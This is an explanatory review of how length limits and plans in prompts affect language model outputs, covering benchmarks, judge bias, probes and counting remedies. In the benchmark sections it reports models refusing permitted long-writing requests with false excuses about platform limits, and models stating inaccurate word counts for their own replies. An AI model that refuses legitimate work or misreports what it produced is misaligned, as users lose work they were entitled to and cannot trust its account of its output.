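# Length limits and plans in prompts: what they do to the content of language model outputs

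## What a length instruction and a plan ask of a language model

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. A length instruction is a request for a reply of a certain length, such as 200 words or three sentences. A plan is an explicit list of parts or steps for the output to follow, such as the headings of a report. Users often make these requests because the reply has to fit a text box, a slide or a template shared across an office. The model still selects which facts to include as it writes, so a reply with the requested length and structure can still leave out or garble what the user needed.

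### Tokens and words

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed list. It can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. At each step, the model calculates how likely each token on the list is to come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a limit set outside the model.

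Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives "trumpet" as one token and "flugelhorn" as four. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 300-word answer takes roughly 400 tokens. The ratio varies with the model and the language.

The instruction "write 50 words" enters the model as a few more tokens, which can only change which tokens are likely to follow. Nothing in this loop counts words, so whatever sense of length a model has comes from training. An older version of Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, from the time of its Claude 3 models, advised customers to limit sentences or paragraphs rather than words, on the grounds that models deal in tokens. The current version, which recommends Claude Haiku 5.5, no longer includes this warning. That is consistent with newer models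 being better at word counts, but companies rewrite their help pages for many reasons, and only measurement can settle whether the models have improved.

Software can also give the model a count. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature in which a server inserts a running countdown of the remaining tokens into the conversation, so the model can pace its work. The smallest budget is 20,000 tokens and covers everything the model does on a long task, including its intermediate working, so the feature doesn't help with a 50-word answer.

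### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A model with only this training may continue a request instead of answering it. Given "Write 50 words about volcanoes", it might well produce another school exercise. Developers then train the model to answer requests, which is called instruction tuning. They show it requests paired with good replies, and usually go on to reward replies that people or other models rate highly. Models learn to follow length instructions largely at this stage.

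Models differ a good deal in how much they write when the prompt leaves length open. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as fitting the length of its reply to the complexity of the task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted responses. These defaults matter when interpreting any experiment on length, because a 100-word cap removes nothing from a reply that would have been 90 words long but two thirds of one that would have been 300.

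Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate working before the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls the units of this working reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but usually does not see. A user who asks for 50 words normally means the length of the answer, not of the working. The model can also use the working to draft a reply, count its words and cut it before the user sees anything, which a model without this working cannot do.

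### What each length control can guarantee

A length instruction can be a cap (at most 50 words), a floor (at least 1,000 words) or an exact target. How often models obey varies widely with the model and the length, but anyone can check by counting the words. A cap requires the model to leave material out, a floor requires more text whether or not there is more to say, and an exact target can require either, depending on how much the model would otherwise have written.

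A vague request such as "be brief" gives no number to check the output against. But Anthropic recommends a short instruction of this sort for Claude Opus 5 and calls it effective. Unlike a fixed number, such a request also leaves the model free to write more where the material needs it.

A hard token limit is the only length control that comes with a guarantee, and it guarantees only a maximum. It stops generation after a fixed number of tokens but doesn't make the text more concise. Anthropic cautioned in the Claude 3 era that the text may end mid-sentence or mid-word. A reply cut off this way carries a label identifying the cause, which Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to check before they use the text. There is no matching setting for a minimum, and OpenAI tells users who need one to ask for it in the prompt. With reasoning models, the limit covers both the reasoning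 and the answer, so a tight limit can run out before the answer has properly begun.

Some vendors also offer a verbosity setting, a switch outside the prompt. OpenAI's has the positions low, medium and high, and in the company's own description it ["influences detail level but not hard limits"](#)

OpenAI promises only that this switch will tend to affect length, not that it will produce a particular length. The switch is easy to confuse with an effort setting, which controls how much a model works on a problem. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, changing the effort setting on Claude Fable 5.2 barely changes reply length.

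### Kinds of plan

The user often supplies the plan, for example as the headings of a report, but a prompt can also ask the model to write an outline first and then the full text. The model's outline becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it affects the later tokens much as a user's outline would. The two cases differ in who chose the parts and whether anyone looked at them before the writing began. A good outline can keep a long text focused, but if the outline omits a topic, the text will probably leave it out too.

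Plans for agents cover a longer stretch of work. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. It reads a file or runs a command, receives the result and chooses its next action. Its plan is a list of phases, such as "reproduce the bug, find the cause, write a fix, run the tests". In the second phase, the agent may discover that the bug lies somewhere else, and the remaining phases then describe work that no longer makes sense.

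Plan adherence is how closely the finished text, or the sequence of actions, matches the plan in content and order. Putting a plan in the prompt does not guarantee adherence. Software that sends a separate request for each part can enforce the order of the parts, but not what the model puts in them. High adherence can also be a bad sign. If an outline contains the heading "Effects on children" and the sources have nothing on children, a model that follows the outline has to leave the section nearly empty or make something up. A plan for an agent may also include steps the model would have taken anyway. Anthropic advises users of Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step", because the model already checks its work, and reports that this saves tokens with no loss in quality.

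### Four measures and an example

Compliance is whether the output satisfies the stated constraint, regardless of its quality. Completeness is the share of the content needed for a good answer that the output includes. Factual precision is the share of the output's factual statements that are true. Faithfulness is whether the source text given to the model supports the output's statements. Researchers commonly measure these by splitting an output into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checking them one by one.

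An invented case shows how far the measures can come apart. A water company sends out a notice, and a resident gives it to a model and asks what to do. The notice makes ten points that matter:

- The water goes off on Tuesday at 9 am.
- It comes back at 5 pm.
- The work affects homes north of the river.
- Residents must then boil tap water before drinking it.
- They must keep doing so until the company publishes a clear test result.
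- That will be Friday at the earliest.
- Washing in unboiled water is safe.
- Babies under six months need bottled water.
- The town hall has bottled water for free.
- People who cannot get there can phone for a delivery.

The model's 300-word answer contains all ten points, along with a greeting, a restatement of the question and a closing summary. The resident then asks for the same thing in at most 50 words and gets this:

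> Your water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to 5 pm if you live north of the river. From then until Friday, boil tap water before drinking it to kill bacteria. Free bottled water is available at the town hall.

This is 42 words long, so it complies. It contains seven atomic facts if the two times count separately, and five of them match the notice. "Boiling kills bacteria" is true, but the notice does not mention it. "Until Friday" is wrong because the notice gives Friday only as the earliest date boiling might end.

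| Measure | 300-word answer | 42-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the 50-word cap | no | yes |
| Completeness | 10 of 10 points | 5 of 10 points |
| Factual precision | all facts true | 6 of 7 facts true |
| Faithfulness | all facts supported | 5 of 7 facts supported |

A benchmark that only counts words would score the short answer higher. Factual precision alone can also mislead, because an output can avoid errors by containing very little. The single sentence "Your water will be off on Tuesday" would score 100%. The count of ten points gives the advice about babies the same weight as the time the repair starts. A hard limit of 67 tokens, or about fifty words, would have cut the long answer off after the greeting, the restated question and perhaps the times on Tuesday.

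### Model judges and their taste for length

Checking facts by hand is slow, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores outputs one at a time or picks the better of two. Model judges are reputed to favor longer answers. This is a serious problem in experiments on length, because a judge with that bias will rate a shortened answer lower even if it has lost no information.

People also favour longer answers to some extent. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, reported a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in human ones. Such figures are hard to interpret, though, since a longer answer may win because it contains more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, and a fair judge would have called a tie. The bias score, which was the share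 of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12, which on 50 pairs is a margin of only six verdicts. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, so even those that rewarded padding could usually tell when content was missing.

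Newer language model judges seem to penalise padding, which older judges favoured. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions and told them to ignore length. Both answers in a pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. The researchers then added redundant padding to one answer and compared the verdicts before and after. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, moved 9 to 13 percentage points towards the padded answer. When the clearer answer was padded, five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, moved 10 to 19 points away from it. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but it may partly be sound judgment, because the better answer was chosen for its clarity and redundant sentences make a text less clear.

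Scores in a length experiment therefore depend on which judge model gave them. An older judge's scores may overstate the harm a word limit does, and a judge from late 2026 may score a short answer higher just because it lacks filler. Counts of atomic facts depend less on the choice of judge, although they also often rely on a model to split the text into facts and check them.

They are also closer to what a user would want to know. If a cap removes only greetings, repetition and closing summaries, the reader loses nothing and saves time. But padding and content are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic's suggested wording for shorter replies includes "Keep disclaimers and caveats short", which is sensible for most replies. In the water notice, though, the caveat was that Friday is only the earliest date, and a resident who never sees it may drink unsafe water on Saturday. Floors and plans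 raise the same problem, since the text they add may be information, filler or invention. The evidence has to show whether each kind of control removes padding, or removes or alters content.

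## Benchmarks: do models write the length they are asked for?

Researchers measure compliance by repeatedly asking a model for a set length and counting the words in its responses. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models this way. Its benchmark has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each task comes with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and each length is used as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, for a total of 10,800 prompts. One prompt asks how to use the programming tool Git and ends "Your response must be at least 1024 words long."

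The paper came out in May 2025, and its scores are for models from that spring or earlier, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which their makers have since replaced.

### How LIFEBench scores a reply

The first of its two formulas is the length deviation (LD), which expresses the miss as a share of the request:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

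With a target of 1,000 words, a reply of 800 words has a deviation of −0.2 and a reply of 1,200 words has one of +0.2. Averages of this number can mislead. Those two replies average to zero, as if both had been perfect, and a single runaway reply can swamp all the others, since 2,000 words in answer to a 16-word request is a deviation of over 12,000%. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a length score (LS), which has a maximum of 100:

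- If the reply is too short, LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD).
- If the reply is on target or too long, LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD).

The 800-word reply scores 100 × e^(−1), or about 37, and the 1,200-word reply scores 100 × e^(−0.4), or about 67. The researchers penalise the shortfall more because a user can delete surplus text but has to write whatever is missing. That makes sense for a draft essay, but less sense for a form that accepts at most 1,000 words, where only the shorter reply is usable. The researchers chose the constants 5 and 2 themselves, and other values would spread the models' scores differently.

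A reply that meets a maximum or minimum length scores 100. A reply that breaks the limit loses as many points as it would if the limit were an exact target. A score of 60 means the reply is about 10% too short or 26% too long.

### Exact targets, caps and floors

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, at 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on at 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. Maximum lengths looked far easier, with 19 models above 90. Only six models passed 90 on minimum lengths, because most models failed when the minimum was long. The table gives length scores for three models.

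| Model | Instruction | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | exact | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | cap | 98.4 | 89.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | floor | 99.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | exact | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| o3-mini | cap | 99.2 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | floor | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 76.2 |
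| Gemini 2.5 Pro | exact | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | cap | 97.1 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | floor | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 91.6 | 65.5 |

At long targets, models usually wrote far too little. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for exactly 8,192 words, it fell short by 86% on average, which means replies of roughly 1,150 words. Fifteen of the 26 models averaged no more than 4,096 words on this request, and the highest score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.4. At mid-range targets, models could also write too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded a 1,024-word target by more than half. Most models ran longer in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o mini averaged 4% under a 128-word target in English and 39% over a 128-character target in Chinese.

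Part of the collapse at 8,192 words comes from the test itself. Nine of the models, including both DeepSeek models and the Qwen models, had a maximum output of 8,192 tokens. That is about 6,100 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so these models could not have complied in English. A reply that stopped at that limit would score about 29. The limit does not explain the results for GPT-4o and o3-mini, which could output up to 16,384 and 100,000 tokens.

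High scores on caps need the most careful reading, because a very short answer satisfies a cap. In an extension of the test, Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-4o up to 16,384 words. It wrote about 650, or 4% of the limit, and scored a perfect 100. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro had the best average on caps, at 99.9, but it also wrote too little when the prompt named an exact short length. When asked for 16 words in English, it averaged nine or ten. A response that only apologized would also score 100, so scores on caps don't measure whether an answer is complete.

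Minimum lengths have the opposite weakness. Several of the smaller open models sometimes wrote more than 8,192 words, and the researchers often found meaningless repetition in these replies. A reply like this still earns full marks for length when the prompt sets only a minimum. The researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample of replies for quality, but measuring what a reply loses by complying with a length instruction requires separate experiments.

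### Summaries

Nineteen of the 26 models had their lowest exact-target scores on summaries, the task where people most often want a length limit. The gap was widest at short lengths. The documents were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, so the researchers suspected that long inputs were the cause. To check, they used some of the documents at three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asked the models to continue each text to a set length. The scores of 21 models fell as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points. Longer inputs helped somewhat with the longest targets, presumably because they gave the models more to write about.

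The evidence on summaries is thinner than the rest, with only 40 documents. Some of the requests are also odd, such as an 8,192-word summary of a 10,000-word report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once objected to such a request, saying that a summary should be concise, and then wrote one of normal length. LIFEBench counts that as a failure, though many users would have preferred the shorter summary.

### What models report about their own length

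A user might ask the model how many words it wrote instead of counting them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the prompt that told the model to end its reply with the actual word count, not the target. They used a subset of 60 tasks and lengths of 128 words or more.

Most models overshot the shorter targets and undershot the longer ones, and the word counts they reported were closer to the target than to the actual length. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, always reported the number the prompt had requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini consistently reported fewer words than they had produced. The reports from o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate than most, and these models also did better on the main test. Poor tracking of length may cause some of the misses, but stronger models may simply be better at both tasks.

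In a second test, models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. The markers from o3-mini and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking stayed close to 100 words apart at every length, while those from Qwen2.5-7B were 50 to 800 words apart. These results are a reason for users to count words with software.

### Stopping early and refusing

Some replies to long requests were short because the model refused. Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "platform limitations". They counted a reply containing one as a direct refusal if it had under 100 words, and otherwise as a refusal with an attempt, for example an apology followed by an outline or an opening chapter. Requests for up to 1,024 words produced almost no refusals of either kind. At 8,192 words, the two kinds together made up more than 10% of replies on average, and close to half for o1-mini and o3-mini. Most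 of o3-mini's were direct refusals, while o1-mini more often apologised and wrote part of the text.

The count for the second category is probably somewhat inflated, because a long story in which one character tells another "I'm sorry" contains the same phrase, and creative writing made up a third of the tasks. The count of direct refusals doesn't have this problem.

The reasons the models gave for refusing were often false. GPT-4o described an 8,192-word script as beyond the practical scope of the platform, though it would have fitted within the model's output limit. The scores for o3-mini suggest that it could write at this length. When asked for "at least 8,192 words", it scored 76.2 and fell short by only 12% on average, but when asked for "equal to 8,192 words", it scored 16.7. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught OpenAI's models to refuse overly long requests, but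 this can't explain every refusal, because some models that had never had such training also refused.

Models scored much higher when they had an outline. The researchers wrote content plans resembling a book's table of contents, let four models use them to refine the prompt, and then asked for 8,192 words of creative writing. Scores rose to between 66.6 and 76.4, from baselines between 1.7 and 12.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the baselines average over all four kinds of task, but that could hardly explain a gain of more than 57 points. Much of the shortfall seems to have come from how the models approached a long text, and less from an inability to produce one.

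### Does thinking first help?

LIFEBench reports that reasoning models comply best with length instructions, and o3-mini scored highest, but the results were mixed when the same model was tested with thinking on and off. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on exact targets from 55.4 to 61.3 and Qwen3-235B's from 52.1 to 57.7. Qwen3-32B's score barely changed, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 44.0, compared with 48.4 for the standard version.

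Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted words in its reasoning, which worked for a 16-word story but not for a 1,024-word one. For the shorter story, it drafted sentences, numbered the words, found one draft a word short and tried again until it had exactly 16, using 466 words of reasoning. For the longer story, it used 5,910 words of reasoning and declared its draft to be exactly 1,024 words long, but the story it delivered had 1,088.

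Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, more carefully isolated the effect of built-in thinking by switching it on and off while keeping the prompts and model weights the same. The study tested five Qwen3 models and four from Tencent's Hunyuan family on IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as "at least 300 words" or "no commas".

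Overall pass rates hardly changed. Thinking cost the Qwen3 models between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, while three of the Hunyuan models gained a little and one stayed level. Underneath, though, between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse, and the direction depended on the kind of rule:

- Five kinds improved or held steady. They were word counts, letter counts, numbers of highlighted sections, numbers of placeholders, and a set first word for a given paragraph. Across the Qwen3 models this group gained 5.3 points.
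- Nine kinds got worse, by 8.5 points across the Qwen3 models. They included writing without commas, keeping to capitals or lower case, ending with an exact phrase and repeating the prompt word for word.
- The other eleven, among them numbers of sentences and paragraphs, showed no stable direction.

Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models with the groups unchanged. In those models, the first group gained 11 to 20 points and the second lost 5 to 10.

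Length explains much of the loss on exact-format rules. Thinking made the final answers longer on average, and each extra sentence is another chance for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it only roughly shows how much of the loss is due to length.

Thinking did not eliminate false word counts either. When a prompt asked for two poems of at least 300 words in total, Qwen3-1.7B planned 150 words for each and finished with "Word count: 300", but the checker counted 247.

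*The Instruction Gap* (2026), which compared 13 models on the kind of instructions companies write, found a modest overall benefit from thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions without thinking and 1,094 with it, or 9% fewer. This need not conflict with the Qwen3 results, since the total depends on the mix of rules in the test. There is some reason to turn thinking on when a text must have a certain word count, but leaving it off may work better when the text must contain no commas, at least on models like these.

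### A length limit among other rules

Real prompts rarely contain only a length limit. A further LIFEBench test also required the output to be in Markdown, HTML or LaTeX. The researchers stripped out the formatting codes before counting words, so the codes could not cause a miss. Most scores still fell, particularly at 128 and 2,048 words. GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 62.8 to 50.5 at 128 words when it had to use Markdown. Among the exceptions, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash improved a good deal at 512 words.

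Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how compliance falls as the number of rules grows. The October study gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, lists of meaningless words to copy, with rules for replacing certain words with others. Each rule had one right outcome, and obeying one never made another harder. Across 2,958 requests with 1 to 256 rules, the model could make 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules. When every word had to change, the limit was 18 or 19. Each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, and the model followed rules late in a long list less reliably than early ones. With 256 rules, all nine answers lost their structure entirely.

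If a model followed each of 38 rules 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about one answer in seven would be free of mistakes. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which errors compound in the same way with ordinary instructions. GPT-4o met a single requirement 94% of the time. Given ten at once, it met each one 85% of the time, but it met all ten in only 21% of answers. When a model judge checked the answers instead of a program, it passed 66% of them. Studies that rely on model judges may therefore greatly overstate compliance.

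Word replacement is an artificial task, so the capacity figures don't show how many rules a business prompt can safely contain. Its rules are independent by design, while a word limit competes with nearly everything else in the prompt. "Use five paragraphs" and "cover all six products" are both harder to obey in a 100-word reply. Length rules can also be hard by themselves. In the same experiment by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o hit an exact character count only 62% of the time when that was the only rule, whereas it always avoided commas when told to.

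### What has changed with the models of 2026

Most of the models in LIFEBench could not reach 4,096 words even when the prompt asked for 8,192. Newer models write much more. In *MA-Bench* (October 2026), which tests models on writing operational plans, GPT-6 Astra wrote between 5,794 and 8,728 words when there was no cap. For newer models, limiting the length of long replies has become the more pressing problem.

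The same study had a condition with a cap of 3,000 words. The table shows results at medium effort.

| Model | Plans over 3,000 words | Shortest and longest plan, in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,146 and 2,504 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1,638 and 2,569 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 1,482 and 2,668 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 101 and 3,798 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 2,846 and 7,069 |
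| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 4,326 and 6,940 |

A provider's content filter ended nine of Claude Fable 5.1's plans, which may account for its very short ones. Under LIFEBench's formula for caps, a typical plan from Claude Opus 5 (3,654 words) would score 65, and a typical one from Gemini 3.8 Flash (5,239 words) would score 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8 on caps of 2,048 words in 2025, but the difference doesn't show that Google's models have got worse at this, because most LIFEBench tasks would not have drawn 2,000 words from a model even without a cap. A cap does constrain a plan that would otherwise run to 7,000 words, and newer models from the same company can differ completely in how well they keep to it.

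The effort setting mattered for only some models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 47% more at high effort than at low, but stayed under the cap at both settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash went over the cap in every plan at every setting.

Comparisons between benchmarks also depend on how each one phrases the request and counts the words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on six wordings of a request for the same exact word count. It accepts only a perfect match, so a 999-word reply to a request for 1,000 fails, whereas LIFEBench would give it 99.5. It splits all visible text, including headings, at spaces, so "well-known" counts as one word, while LIFEBench counts it as two. Rewording a request can also lower scores substantially. In work by Dong and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, a model got credit for an IFEval task only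 if it also passed reworded versions of it. GPT-5's score fell the least, by 18%, and the largest fall was 62%.

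## Diagnostic studies: why models miss a length, and what corrects it

A model that writes 300 words when asked for 200 may have targeted the wrong length or miscounted as it wrote, and the finished text doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have looked for information about length inside the model and separately tested the steps that writing to a length requires. Their results suggest that counting is the main weakness, and several of the remedies use software to do the counting.

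### Length in a model's activations

For every token a model processes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on activations to test what information they carry. To build a probe for length, researchers give a model many prompts, save its activations just before the first token of each reply, and count the tokens in the finished reply. They then train the probe to predict the count from the saved activations. If the probe also does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contained information about the reply's length before the model had written any of it.

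Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did this with four small models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths for the instruction-tuned versions, and more weakly for the versions without instruction tuning. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately. Because the probes were very small networks, the information was probably already in the activations rather than computed by the probes.

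Other probes in the study predicted which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct. Other researchers have used probes to predict when a ban on certain words will shorten an answer.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, which may be too strong a word. A probe that detected only the kind of question would still predict length fairly well, because a request to explain the role of the oceans draws a long answer and a request for the capital of France draws a short one. The researchers also did not establish whether the model uses the information, which would require altering the activations and seeing whether the length changed.

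The models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers. When the prompt told them to estimate the number of tokens before answering, the estimates from models without instruction tuning had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and those from tuned models were only slightly better. Most models also misjudged their own word counts in LIFEBench's self-report test. But the comparison with the probes disadvantaged the models, because it set each estimate against an answer from a separate run and asked for tokens, a unit that models handle much worse than words.

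*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used probes to separate planning a length from keeping track of it. The probes were applied to Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the first token of the reply, where they can find only an expected length, and at the last token, where they can find a record of what the model has written. At the first token, the early layers held almost no information about length, but it appeared sharply at around the tenth layer. At the last token, a probe could read the length from the second layer onwards.

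The probe's result for the last token may reflect only the token's position, which a model has to represent to make sense of word order. Still, it suggests that a model can carry some information about length and miss its target anyway. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the misses to the lack of an internal representation of length, and they designed their training method to build one. Probes did best overall on the model trained this way, at both tokens.

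### Which part of the task fails

A person writing a 500-word story might divide the words among the parts of the story, keep count while writing, and bring the text to an end at the right point. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, split the task along these lines into four abilities. They measured the error in each for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B:

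- **Identifying** means recognising where each word begins and ends. The model went through a text and numbered every word, and the researchers compared its last number with the true count. They subtracted the error that remained when they replaced every word with the letter A.
- **Counting** means keeping the total right. The model now gave a number only once every few words, so it had to add up the words in between without writing anything down. The researchers subtracted the identifying error from the result.
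- **Planning** means dividing the target among the parts. The model wrote a plan with a word count for each part, and the researchers compared the sum with the target.
- **Aligning** means stopping at the right point. The error is the gap between the target and the model's own running count when it stopped.

Counting contributed the most error, followed by identifying, aligning and planning. The word counts that the models planned for each section added up almost exactly to the target, but the models had trouble keeping to them. Asking for such a plan before the text still reduced the final miss by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. It made little difference for Llama 3.1 70B and increased the miss by 2.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

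The ranking depends on how Yuan and colleagues assign the blame. They add up the four errors and divide the final miss in proportion:

share of one ability = (its error / sum of the four errors) × final miss

Suppose the errors were 20% for counting, 10% for identifying, 6% for aligning and 4% for planning, and the finished text missed its target by 16%. The formula would attribute 8 of those 16 points to counting. But a model that counts too high and also stops too late might hit the target by luck, and the formula can't represent errors that cancel out. It summarizes reasonably well where models are weak, but it doesn't measure what caused any particular miss.

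The study also found that models counted more accurately when they wrote down the count more often, but that frequent counting disrupted the content and made them stop early. Any remedy that makes a model count as it writes involves this trade-off.

### What the remedies require

Six studies offer remedies, but none had people rate the resulting texts. The evidence on quality comes from model judges and other automatic measures.

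| Remedy | What the user needs | How the researchers checked quality |
|---|---|---|
| Software inserts word counts during writing | control over how the model generates text | model judge |
| The model writes a countdown | a prompt | model judge, overlap with reference summaries |
| The model numbers its words, then rewrites the text | a prompt | model judge |
| Adjusted targets, repeated attempts and revisions | prompts and a word counter | model judge, overlap with reference summaries |
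| Extra training on length | access to the model's weights | automatic quality scores, tests of general ability |
| A second model estimates the remaining length | control over generation and a second model | accuracy on maths problems |

### Word counts inserted by software

Yuan and colleagues used their diagnosis to design MarkerGen, which has three stages. The model first plans the parts and their word counts, then writes a full answer without having to hit the target exactly. Finally, it rewrites this answer while software counts the words and inserts the running total into the text. For a 200-word target, the totals appear after 100, 150, 175 and 188 words, and so on. This spacing lets the model concentrate on content at first and gives it frequent updates near the end. If the text still misses the target, the model tries again, up to a set number of times.

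The researchers tested the method on summaries, stories and questions, using five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The average miss fell from about 18% to under 6%. The baseline was demanding, because the same models planned and wrote several answers without markers, and the researchers kept the one closest to the target. The gain depended on having software insert the markers. When Qwen2.5-32B had to insert them itself, it missed by more than 15% on average.

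GPT-4o mini scored the texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers corrected the scores for its preference for longer texts. MarkerGen scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, mostly by less than 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the method does no serious harm as measured by these scores, though a single overall score could fail to reflect the loss of a caveat.

On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-32B produced better text when it wrote a free draft before the marked version, but its length was less accurate. The draft raised its quality score from 4.28 to 4.54, compared with 4.45 for the method without markers. It missed the target length by 4.5% with the draft and 2.7% without it.

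The main limitation is access. The software has to interrupt the model as it writes, which users of closed models generally cannot do.

### A countdown in the prompt

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, put the counting into the prompt, so their method also works with closed models. The model writes a number before every word, starting from the target and ending at zero. For an eight-word summary of the water company's notice, a shortened version of the prompt would be:

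> Summarise the notice in exactly 8 words. Write `<8>` and one word, then `<7>` and one word, and so on down to `<1>`. After the last word, write `<0>` and stop.

A model that follows these rules might produce `<8>Boil <7>tap <6>water <5>after <4>Tuesday's <3>repairs <2>until <1>cleared. <0>`, and software would then delete the markers. The model never has to keep a total in its activations, because the last number is in the text and it only has to write the next lower one. The full prompt also contains a worked example and a list of typical mistakes, such as ending early or writing a string of numbers with no words between them.

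On 175 tasks with an exact target, GPT-4.1 hit the target 9.7% of the time with a plain instruction and 74.9% with the countdown. Its length score for exact targets on LIFEBench rose from 62.9 to 85.9. Xie and Lee claim in their abstract that compliance on the 175 tasks exceeds 95% and that quality is unharmed, but in their results table GPT-4.1's compliance is 74.9% and its quality score falls from 4.84 to 4.06.

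The judge, o4-mini, scored six of the ten models lower with the countdown and four higher. The researchers chose o4-mini partly because it was good at counting words. If it gave some credit for hitting the target length, the quality of the writing itself may have dropped more than the scores show.

Drafting the text before counting it helped in this study too. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft and then a countdown version within the same reply, it hit the target 66.9% of the time and scored 5.33, which is better than with the plain instruction.

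The countdown can also make failures much worse. In a test with 50-word summaries of news articles, Qwen3-8B hit the target exactly in 91% of cases, up from 5%. But its average miss grew from 7 words to 111, so some of the remaining summaries must have been extremely long. The summaries also matched the reference summaries less closely. Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order, fell from 0.134 to 0.097 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.160 to 0.143 for GPT-4.1. ROUGE is crude because it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. The overlong summaries may also account for part of Qwen's drop.

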